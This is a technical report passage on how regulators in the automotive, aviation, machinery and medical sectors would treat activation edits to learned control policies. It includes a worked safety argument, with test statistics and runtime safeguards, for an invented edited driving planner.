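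The regulation requires a register of software versions with data, such as checksums, that can reveal changes. Editing activations leaves the planner's weights unchanged, so a checksum of the weights wouldn't detect the edit. The record should therefore also cover the vector, its strength, the layer and any sparse autoencoder. For over-the-air updates, the car must also be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state if installation fails. That wouldn't help if an edit installed correctly but made the car drive badly, so the developer would need another way to switch the edit off.

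Approval under Regulation 156 is based on audits, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. Assessors examine the manufacturer's management system and interview the people involved. They would mainly check whether the company has a sound process for judging updates, so a company that checks only for changed weights could miss an edit to the network's activations.

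In the United States, a manufacturer would not normally need NHTSA's approval to send out a steering vector. But Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that an over-the-air update can be a recall, because "recall" is the legal term for how an automaker addresses a safety problem. If a company learned that its planner followed cars through red lights and sent out a vector to correct this, the update would probably be a recall.

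### What regulators are discussing next

None of these standards or regulations appears to mention activation editing. Regulation 156, Hawkins's example, and the published scope, contents list and introduction of ISO/PAS 8800 do not mention it. ISO/PAS 8800 also avoids the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The current editions of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 date from 2018 and 2022, before most of the research on steering control networks.

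In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan raised concerns about end-to-end driving systems, including that people can learn little about their decisions and that the cause of an accident is hard to find. If the car saved its network's activations, they could help investigators. Storing the 384-number query from Gagvani and colleagues' planner ten times a second would take only about 55 megabytes an hour. Investigators would still have to show that a feature active before a crash had contributed to it.

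The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage AI, partly to avoid re-approving each model update. Under such a system, a company might deploy a steering vector without a separate official review, which would make its own tests more important.

The agenda of the UN working group that starts meeting on 7 December 2026 includes parameter adaptation, thresholds for system updates and end-to-end AI. The group's draft proposals are due by January 2029. An update threshold would cover activation edits if it were based on how much the car's behaviour changes, but not if it were based on how many weights change.

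## What aviation, machinery and medical regulators would ask

Aviation authorities judge software largely by how its developers specified, wrote and tested it. This approach works badly for a learned network, and editing the network's activations makes it even harder to apply. Makers of factory robots and medical devices work under different rules, some of which allow edits more readily.

### DO-178C and learned weights

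DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept it. Developers assign the software a level based on the harm its failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). They break the software's requirements into more detailed ones, write code to meet them, and record the links so that a reviewer can trace any piece of code back to the requirement it implements.

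Testers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at levels A and B they must also cover the outcomes of each decision. Code that the tests never reach may do something the requirements don't call for.

Neither tracing code to requirements nor measuring test coverage works for learned weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people can't interpret individual weights well enough to link them to requirements, and that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network. In Gagvani and colleagues' driving planner, for example, the layer that turns 99 inputs into the query has 38,016 weights. The code for that layer can be a short loop of multiplications and additions, so one camera frame runs every line without showing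 whether the car stops at red lights.

A steering vector resembles what DO-178C calls a parameter data item, a file of values that changes how software behaves without changing its code. Developers can verify such a file separately only if they can verify all the behaviour its contents cause. A table of fuel-tank sizes might meet this condition, but a vector that passes through several more layers before it affects the rotors probably wouldn't. The developer would then have to test each new vector together with the network.

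A probe-based edit is easier to specify. A reviewer can trace "move the probe's reading to 3" to a line of code and check the arithmetic. But the probe's reading has no similar link to a requirement such as keeping one metre away from obstacles.

### EASA and FAA guidance

Under EASA's approach, called learning assurance, developers have to show that they found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new and disturbed inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the objectives in EASA's 2024 guidance, one of which is to put numerical bounds on how well the model generalises.

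One such bound is Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a developer tests edited policies in n independent situations drawn from the conditions they will meet in use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true failure rate ≤ observed failure rate + √(ln(m/δ) / 2n)

Here m is the number of edits the developer compared on those tests. With 1,000 tests, δ = 0.05 and a single edit chosen beforehand, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If the developer tried 100 combinations of vector and strength and kept the best, the margin is 6.2 points. An assessor should therefore ask how many edits the developer tried and on which data.

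EASA also asks for explanations that are understandable, reliable and relevant, with different ones for engineers and pilots. Activation studies could help with the engineers' explanations, but reliability is a problem. Li's tests showed that matched features from two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have different effects, so an explanation based on one SAE might not hold for another. EASA expects additional safety measures if developers can't fully explain a model's logic.

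In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking where the system may operate, what it should not be used for, and how people will detect worse performance or unexpected behaviour after deployment. An edit may need narrower limits than the policy it changes. For instance, Das and colleagues tested theirs in a small space, which provides little evidence about outdoor flight. A flight recorder should also store when the edit was active and how large it was.

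Neither authority is ready to approve a network that keeps learning in flight. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, and will at first approve only learned AI. Das and colleagues' steering policy counts as learned AI because its weights stay fixed, even though its edits change 100 times a second. Retraining it would produce a new model to assess.

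The FAA puts more weight on measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes. This approach may suit edited networks better, since developers can measure them like any other network. However, the FAA is starting with low-risk uses. In an early project, Collins Aerospace used a small level D network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, who could ignore the advice. A network that controls a passenger aircraft's rotors would probably be at level A, and EASA will not initially accept machine learning at levels A or B.

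Small drones often face much lighter rules. In the EU, operators can make many low-risk flights without prior authorisation, so most of this evidence matters for larger aircraft or riskier flights.

EASA's newer texts were still proposals in September 2026. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, which proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Another proposal, planned for 2026, would apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new issue of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that can operate with no human present. Both additions matter for a quadrotor policy like the one Das and colleagues edited.

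### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard for machine learning. If both authorities adopt it, developers could follow one process on both sides of the Atlantic. The bodies had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December.

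According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a draft, the planned first issue covers only models that learn offline from labelled examples, stay fixed in service and are at level C or below. It treats the models and the data processing they need as a single unit for assurance, so an assessor would probably judge the policy, sparse autoencoder and steering vector together.

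A linear probe trained on labelled activations would fit this scope, but an SAE would not, because it learns without labels. The quadrotor policy and the steering policy that edits it were both trained with reinforcement learning, so the standard would not cover that system even if its failure could do little harm. EUROCAE plans to produce a report by the end of June 2027 on what is missing for reinforcement learning.

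### IEC 61508 and ISO 10218

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions in industry, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

The software tables in the 2010 edition list AI-based fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Latent Activation Editing, which detects an approaching collision and changes the activations to avoid it, comes close to that description. A developer could still use such a method, but would have to justify it and get the assessor's agreement.

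A companion report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, addresses AI more directly. ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, lists it with ISO/PAS 8800 in an overview of international standards. The report separates AI that performs a safety function from AI used only in development and AI that can affect safety only indirectly. A monitor that stops a robot arm would perform a safety function, while a probe that suggests new tests would be a development tool. The report gives only guidance, but ISO and IEC have been working on a follow-up, TS 22440, that would add requirements.

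Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and Part 2 covers their installation in a workplace. The standard covers functions such as emergency stops and speed limits, which a designer can assign to a conventional controller that the learned policy can't override. An edit to the policy's activations that makes the robot choose a banana instead of a fork would then not affect the emergency stop.

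The edit can still change hazards that the installer has already assessed. If a robot must stop before a person reaches it, the minimum distance between them is roughly

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B

v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the robot's reaction time, T_s is its stopping time and B is its braking distance. The full formula adds margins for measurement error and reach. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds. The required separation is 0.77 metres. If an edit doubles the robot's speed and its deceleration stays the same, the required separation rises to 1.52 metres. Without an independent speed limit, an edit that strengthened Häon and colleagues' "fast" neurons could make a previously safe layout unsafe.

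### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It generally excludes cars, and it excludes aircraft to the extent that aviation law covers the same hazards. An outside body must assess some products, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with similar safety systems built in.

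The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only systems that change themselves after sale. That would exclude a fixed vector and a steering policy with frozen weights, but include a steering policy that kept learning on the factory floor. On a broader reading, it covers any behaviour developed through machine learning. Either steering policy would then clearly qualify, and the vector might too, because it works only through a learned network.

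An edit's purpose also affects whether it counts as a safety function, which is a function that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Buurmeijer and colleagues' edit that kept a robot from choosing a metal fork for a blender arguably fits this definition, while an edit that only makes the robot better at stacking blocks does not.

Extra requirements apply to self-evolving control systems. They must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, let people correct it at all times, and be able to record data on safety-related decisions. The manufacturer keeps this data for a year. For an edited policy, the records would be much more useful if they included the size of each edit.

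A factory that installed its own vector could take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change were a "substantial modification". This means a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures, such as a guard that involves altering the safety control system. A vector that increased the risk without requiring such measures might not qualify. A manufacturer's planned updates are not substantial modifications, but the machine must still meet the safety requirements.

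### FDA change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a medical device manufacturer to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed the manufacturer to include a predetermined change control plan in an earlier submission instead. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the specified changes without another submission.

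FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together

The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the FDA prefers a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test.

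Some steering updates seem to fit such a plan. For example, if a surgical robot uses a vector to slow its needle near blood vessels, the plan could let the manufacturer vary the vector's strength within fixed limits or recalculate it by the same method with data from more hospitals. Each update would have to pass closed-loop tests on simulated or artificial tissue. To show with 95% confidence that harmful contact occurs in under 1% of such procedures, the manufacturer would need 299 test procedures without harmful contact.

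A plan to "add vectors for any bad habits we find later" would be much too vague, which rules out one of the most attractive uses of steering, quickly fixing a problem that nobody anticipated. A plan could also include retraining a learned steering policy, but the policy's possible behaviours are harder to describe and test in advance than those of a single vector with a limited strength.

### How the EU AI Act reaches these products

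Under the AI Act, AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Whether these requirements apply directly depends on the product.

Medical devices are in Section A of the AI Act's first annex, so the Act's duties apply to them directly, alongside medical-device law. Cars and aviation are in Section B, where almost all of the duties come through sector law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the relevant vehicle and aviation rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery to Section B as well, and the Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation,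 to apply by 2 August 2028. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices did not get the same exemption as machinery.

The high-risk duties for AI in Section A products also start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. They start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for separately listed uses such as employment and biometrics.

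The 2026 amendments also changed the definition of a safety component. AI that only optimises performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer can't avoid the duties by calling an edit performance tuning if a bad edit could injure a patient.

A device model on sale before August 2028 can stay on sale without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. The EU gives no numerical threshold for a significant change, so a steering vector that noticeably changed how a surgical robot moved could end the exemption. For a device already under the Act, a change that the manufacturer planned and documented in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification. The FDA takes a similar approach, and both have the weakness that the manufacturer has to anticipate the change.

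### The regimes compared

None of these regimes has a specific route for activation edits, so the last column is an inference from their general rules.

| Regime | Evidence wanted | Change in service | Likely obstacle for an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Links between requirements and code, with tests based on the requirements | Developer verifies each new version | No link from a vector's values to flight behaviour |
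| EASA and FAA guidance | Data quality, measured performance, operating limits and monitoring | Model stays fixed between assessed updates | Early approvals exclude the most critical functions |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | Sound supervised training and verification | No learning in service | Excludes reinforcement learning and levels A and B |
| IEC 61508 | Development methods and failure rates that match the SIL | Developer analyses the impact and verifies again | Advises against AI fault correction at SIL 2 and above |
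| ISO 10218:2025 | Reliable safety functions and a risk assessment of the installation | Installer reviews the risk assessment | New speeds or movements may invalidate the layout |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions | An unplanned change can make the installer legally responsible | Unclear meaning of "self-evolving" |
| FDA change control plan | Specific changes, test protocol and impact assessment | Manufacturer can make authorised changes without a new submission | Cannot list a fix for an unknown habit |
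| EU AI Act (medical devices) | Risk management, data, records, oversight and robustness | Planned changes avoid a new assessment | A significant design change ends the exemption for older devices |

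## A worked safety argument for one edited planner

To get approval for an activation edit, a developer has to turn general requirements like these into an argument about one system. Suppose a company's driving planner scores thousands of candidate paths and sometimes picks one that drifts out of the lane. The company's engineers find three SAE features that seem responsible and set them to zero on every frame, as Motzkus and Bernhard did with GTRS. The company and its test results are invented, but the arithmetic would apply to a real planner.

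### Hazard, requirement and operating limits

The hazard is that the car crosses a lane boundary without a good reason and hits another vehicle or leaves the road. Sometimes the car needs to cross, for example to pass a lorry that has broken down partly in its lane. An edit that penalises every path across a line could leave the car stuck behind the lorry, or worse. The engineers therefore also require the planner to leave its lane when that is the only safe way past. They also require it to keep up with traffic, because the GTRS edit reduced progress.

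The main requirement must include a numerical limit on failures. Suppose the company accepts one unjustified lane departure per million kilometres, and the car meets a scene that could provoke one every 10 kilometres. The whole system may then fail in at most 1 in 100,000 such scenes. The engineers allow the edited planner to fail in 1 in 1,000, and rely on an independent safeguard to stop 99% of the planner's bad paths. The edited GTRS planner still left the drivable area in 12.5% of benchmark scenes, which would be far too often.

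The operating limits define where the claim applies, for example on mapped dual carriageways in dry weather, excluding roadworks where temporary markings contradict the painted ones. Tests can help set these limits. In the stop-sign example by Hawkins, testers increased the haze in images until the detector no longer met its target. The engineers could likewise fade the lane markings in a simulator and set the limit where the edited planner starts to fail.

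### Evidence that the features cause the drift

After finding which features influence which scores, Motzkus and Bernhard also measure how specific each feature is:

g = 1 − (2/(H − 1)) × (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_{H−1})

Here H is the number of scoring heads, and C_k is the share of the feature's influence that goes to the k heads it affects least. A feature that affects all heads equally has g = 0, and one that affects a single head has g = 1. If a feature's influence is split 10%, 10% and 80% across three heads, then C₁ = 0.1, C₂ = 0.2 and g = 0.7. The engineers would prefer features with a high g whose influence falls mainly on lane keeping. Motzkus and Bernhard chose their three features partly because those features influenced several heads, which makes side effects more likely.

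The engineers then zero the features, which should keep the car in its lane in scenes where it drifted, and raise them within their normal range, which should make it drift in scenes where it stayed put. They repeat the test with the controls described earlier, including random active features and a planner that is merely slower. They also look for what in the scene activates the features. If the features respond to worn markings, repainting the markings in the simulator should reduce both the features' activations and the drift.

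If only the zeroing works, the company can still argue that the edit reduces lane departures, but it can't claim to know why. It then knows less about where to look for side effects, so it needs a broader set of tests.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent scenarios without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

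(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, the engineers need about 3,000 closed-loop scenarios without a failure. If one scenario fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they need about 4,700 scenarios in total. If they adjust the edit after a failure, they have to start again with new scenarios, because they have fitted the edit to the old ones.

The scenarios also have to be independent. Suppose the engineers cut 3,000 scenarios from 100 recorded drives and let the planner drive each one in simulation. Scenarios from the same drive share a road, the weather and the light, so their outcomes are correlated. A common approximation for the effective number is

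n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of scenarios per drive and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 scenarios are worth about 440, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.7%.

Splitting the target between planner and safeguard appears to save a great deal of testing. A system that has to meet 1 in 100,000 on its own needs 300,000 clean trials, whereas 3,000 for the planner and 300 for the safeguard make 3,300. (With 95% confidence in each bound, the company has at least 90% confidence in both.)

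But multiplying the two rates is valid only if the safeguard stops 99% of the planner's own failures. A planner that fails in 1 in 1,000 scenarios takes about 300,000 scenarios to produce 300 failures, which cancels the saving in test scenarios. The engineers would have to insert bad paths instead and show that these resemble the planner's own. Bad paths inserted on a clear day would not reveal that low sun hides the lane markings from both the planner and the safeguard.

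### Comparing the planner with and without the edit

To find out what the edit changes, the engineers run both versions of the planner on the same scenarios. This set should include many difficult scenes, so its failure rates don't describe ordinary driving. Suppose 1,000 scenarios give these results:

| | Edited planner safe | Edited planner unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner safe | 918 | 12 |
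| Original planner unsafe | 40 | 30 |

Only the 52 scenarios where the outcomes differ show which version is better. If the edit made no difference overall, each of them would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

z = (40 − 12)/√(40 + 12) ≈ 3.9

A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tests, so the edit almost certainly reduces failures on this kind of scenario. If the simulator includes random noise, some outcomes will change even without an edit, so the engineers should also run the original planner twice and count the changes.

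The engineers still need to replay each of the 12 new failures, find the moment when the two versions first chose different paths, and check whether inserting the SAE without the edit causes the same failure. If seven of the 12 involve an obstacle partly in the lane, the edit has broken the requirement to leave the lane when necessary. The edit does more harm than good on this test set if the new failures are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as the 40 it removed.

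The choice of scenarios can hide new failures altogether. The unedited policy crashed in every quadrotor run that Das and colleagues selected, so no run could have gone from safe to unsafe. McNemar's test would still give z ≈ 47 for these runs, because 2,175 of them became collision-free.

### Timing, hardware and version control

An SAE that selects its most active features has to calculate all of them, even if the edit changes only three. If the planner scores 8,292 paths per frame, as GTRS does, and the SAE turns 256 values into 256 features for each path, the encoder needs about 540 million multiplications per frame. A car's graphics chip can easily handle that, but the engineers have to measure the longest delay rather than the average. At 25 m/s, a car travels another half a metre before reacting if the delay grows by 20 milliseconds.

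They also have to decide what happens when the SAE misses its deadline. Using the unedited activation would bring back the original hazard without warning, so handing over to the safeguard is safer. To check the hardware, they replay the same recorded frames on both the development computer and the car's computer and investigate every frame where the chosen paths differ.

The safety argument covers only one exact combination of planner, SAE and edit, so the car should verify their checksums before each drive and disable self-driving if any has changed. Otherwise an ordinary update could install a retrained planner but keep the old edit, which would then suppress three features that no longer mean the same thing.

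### Monitoring in use and rollback

Once cars are on the road, the company tracks unjustified lane departures, safeguard interventions, and hard braking without an obvious cause. It compares each rate with the rate it predicted from testing. If the company expects two interventions per 10,000 kilometres, six or more in that distance would occur by chance only 1.7% of the time and should prompt an investigation. A shift in the average size of the edit could be an early sign that the cars are encountering unfamiliar scenes.

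Switching off the edit brings back the original planner, which drifts out of its lane. The rollback plan therefore needs another safeguard, such as a lower speed limit, a shorter list of permitted roads or taking the cars out of service. The engineers should test any restricted driving mode in advance, and the car should change modes only while parked, because a switch during a manoeuvre could suddenly change its path.

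### Safeguards outside the network

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes safeguards that check an unverified controller's commands and replace unsafe ones. In one example, from May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16. As the aircraft dived, an automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system didn't need information about the pilot's state, and a similar safeguard in a car wouldn't need the planner's activations.

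The F-16 system has a simplex architecture, which pairs a complex main controller with a simple backup, a monitor and a switch. One version works like this:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to, and simulates the backup controller from there.
3. If the simulated car stays within its limits and ends in a known safe state, such as standing still in a safe place, the switch lets the command through.
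4. If not, the backup takes over.

A safe way out always exists because the monitor confirmed one before it allowed the previous command. This assumes that the safeguard has the car's correct position and speed, that its model of the brakes and steering is accurate, and that the final state is safe, which may not be true of a car stopped in a motorway lane.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't have to match the planner's abilities. But the planner can operate only where the backup could bring the car to safety. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) enlarges that region by switching between several backup controllers. The backup also doesn't always need to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of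 Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks at run time can replace advance verification, and uses neural networks as controllers to prevent collisions in simulated groups of F-16s.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers this kind of run-time safeguard as an alternative to fully assuring a complex function at the design stage. A carmaker could borrow the standard's structure but would still have to meet the rules for cars.

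A control barrier function corrects commands instead of switching to a backup. The engineers define a function h of the car's state x that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At every step, a solver finds the smallest change to the planner's command that keeps h from falling too fast:

minimise ‖u − u_planner‖² subject to dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

Here u is the corrected command and γ sets how quickly the car may approach the edge. As a simplified example, let h be the distance to the lane boundary and u the car's sideways speed towards it. Then dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes u ≤ γh. With γ = 1 per second and the car 0.4 metres from the boundary, the filter allows at most 0.4 m/s, so it would reduce a planner command of 0.7 m/s to 0.4 m/s. The limit shrinks as the car gets closer, so the car never crosses the line.

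Real steering controls sideways acceleration rather than speed, so h has to account for how quickly the car can stop moving sideways. The method also assumes that an acceptable command always exists, but a narrow gap between an obstacle and the lane edge may leave none. Papers differ on how smooth such filters are. Hobbs and colleagues associate rapid switching with simplex designs and smoother corrections with barrier functions, whereas Jäger and colleagues attribute rapid switching to filters. The engineers would have to measure the switching on their own car.

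Checking paths against written rules is simpler still and suits a planner that ranks thousands of them. The checker works down the list, rejects any path that crosses a boundary without permission, and accepts the first that passes. If none does, the car uses its backup stop. Yang and Wang write such rules in temporal logic, with templates such as

G(C → F[0, Δt] R)

which means that whenever condition C holds, response R must follow within time Δt. Their monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time of the network it watched. A path check assumes that the map or lane detector is right and that the car can follow the path it approves, which it may fail to do on ice.

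The company can verify all three safeguards separately from the planner and, according to Hobbs and colleagues, doesn't have to repeat that work when the planner changes. After revising its edit, it would still need to test the planner and safeguard together, because an edited planner that triggers the safeguard more often will produce more sudden corrections. False alarms also affect whether people use a safeguard. One pilot said a single unnecessary recovery by the F-16 system would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

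The safeguard should use different algorithms or sensors from the planner, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends, because verifying it separately doesn't make its failures independent of the planner's. For a camera-based planner, the safeguard could be a lane check based on a map and satellite positioning.

### Latent safety filters

Some hazards are hard to express as a distance or a rule. A latent safety filter learns to recognise them from a network's activations but, like an external safeguard, overrides the action rather than editing the activations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, start with a world model, which encodes camera images as activations z and predicts how they change after an action. They train a classifier ℓ(z) to be negative when a failure has already happened, and then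 learn a value that looks ahead:

V(z) = min(ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′))

Here z′ is the predicted next activation. If V is negative, the model predicts failure whatever the robot does. When V falls below a small positive threshold, the filter picks the action with the highest predicted value.

In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. On a real arm that lifted an open bag of sweets, it cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but sweets still spilled in about a quarter of runs. Even a perfectly computed filter of this kind would assure safety only relative to its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) gives an example in which the world model, in an unfamiliar situation, predicted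 that the robot would jump from a dangerous state to a safe one.

The source of the filter's activations matters a great deal. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, compared three sources in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball past a block that only the camera could detect. They calibrated each filter to miss about 2% of all hazards.

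| Activations that the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Block hazards missed | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| A separate safety encoder's | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of goals, and 37% of its runs ended against a wall. The separate encoder removed most collisions without lowering the share of goals reached, but 6% of runs still ended against a wall, compared with at most 1% with the other filters.

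To explain the difference, the researchers grouped similar activations and actions into cells. With the planner's own activations, 96–97% of safe actions shared a cell with a hazard, compared with 44–46% with the separate encoder's. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least that share of safe actions to catch every hazard in the data. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the filter on the planner's activations never distinguished the dangerous scene from the safe one.

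The planner's encoder had discarded the block, so no filter or edit that relied only on the encoder's activations could have responded to it. The same applies to the company's planner if its backbone discards worn lane markings. The 2% limit may also be unreliable, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated it on random actions, which may differ from a planner's.

### Editing, filtering or retraining

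| Option | What it changes | Main assumption | Work to redo after the planner's weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation edit | The planner's internal values | The features mean the same thing in new scenes | SAE, choice of features and all driving tests |
| Simplex | Who controls the car | The backup can always reach safety | Joint tests |
| Control barrier function | The command | Accurate state and vehicle model | Joint tests |
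| Path check | The choice of path | Correct map and complete rules | Joint tests |
| Latent filter with its own encoder | The action | Training data cover the hazard | Calibration and joint tests |
| Retraining | The planner's weights | New data correct the fault without harming other skills | All driving tests |

The best argument for editing is that it can address a cause that an external filter can't detect. Suppose the planner prefers paths that run 5 centimetres inside the lane boundary. Each one passes the path check, but a gust of wind could push the car over the line. Stricter rules would reject more paths, including some good ones. An edit could instead make the planner prefer the middle of the lane, which would also reduce how often the safeguard has to step in.

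Das and colleagues add that editing avoids the solver and the precise state estimates that barrier functions need. They also say that combining barrier functions with a learned policy typically requires changing the policy's architecture, but a filter of the kind Hobbs and colleagues describe can treat the policy as a black box. A barrier function limits every command under stated assumptions, but editing offers no such guarantee because the effect of zeroing three features depends on everything the planner computes afterwards.

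Retraining can teach the planner a skill it never learned, and the car doesn't need to run an SAE afterwards. In *FeaXDrive* (2026), penalizing sharp curvature during training reduced the share of paths that turned too sharply from 7.51% to 0.13%, but barely changed how often paths left the drivable area. Guiding paths back towards the drivable area while the planner generated them cut that rate from 5.06% to 2.54%.

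A safeguard can also supply training data. In Phan, Grosu and colleagues' *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), a neural controller continues to learn after its unsafe commands trigger the backup, and can later regain control. A carmaker would probably retrain the controller offline, so that it could test the new weights before releasing them.

Retraining costs more than editing and can damage existing skills, but the company needs much the same driving tests after either. Editing mainly saves time in finding a fault and trying a fix. A sensible plan would be to use the edit to identify the cause, collect scenes that activate the three features strongly, and retrain on them. The edit would stay in the car only if retraining failed.

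Current evidence supports using these features as a debugging aid, where a mistake does little harm. An advisory monitor is also reasonable if its alarms only trigger data saving or human review of a scene, and it beats a monitor that uses the planned path alone. Once the edit had passed the simulated tests, the company could try it on a test track, behind an independent safeguard and with a safety driver.
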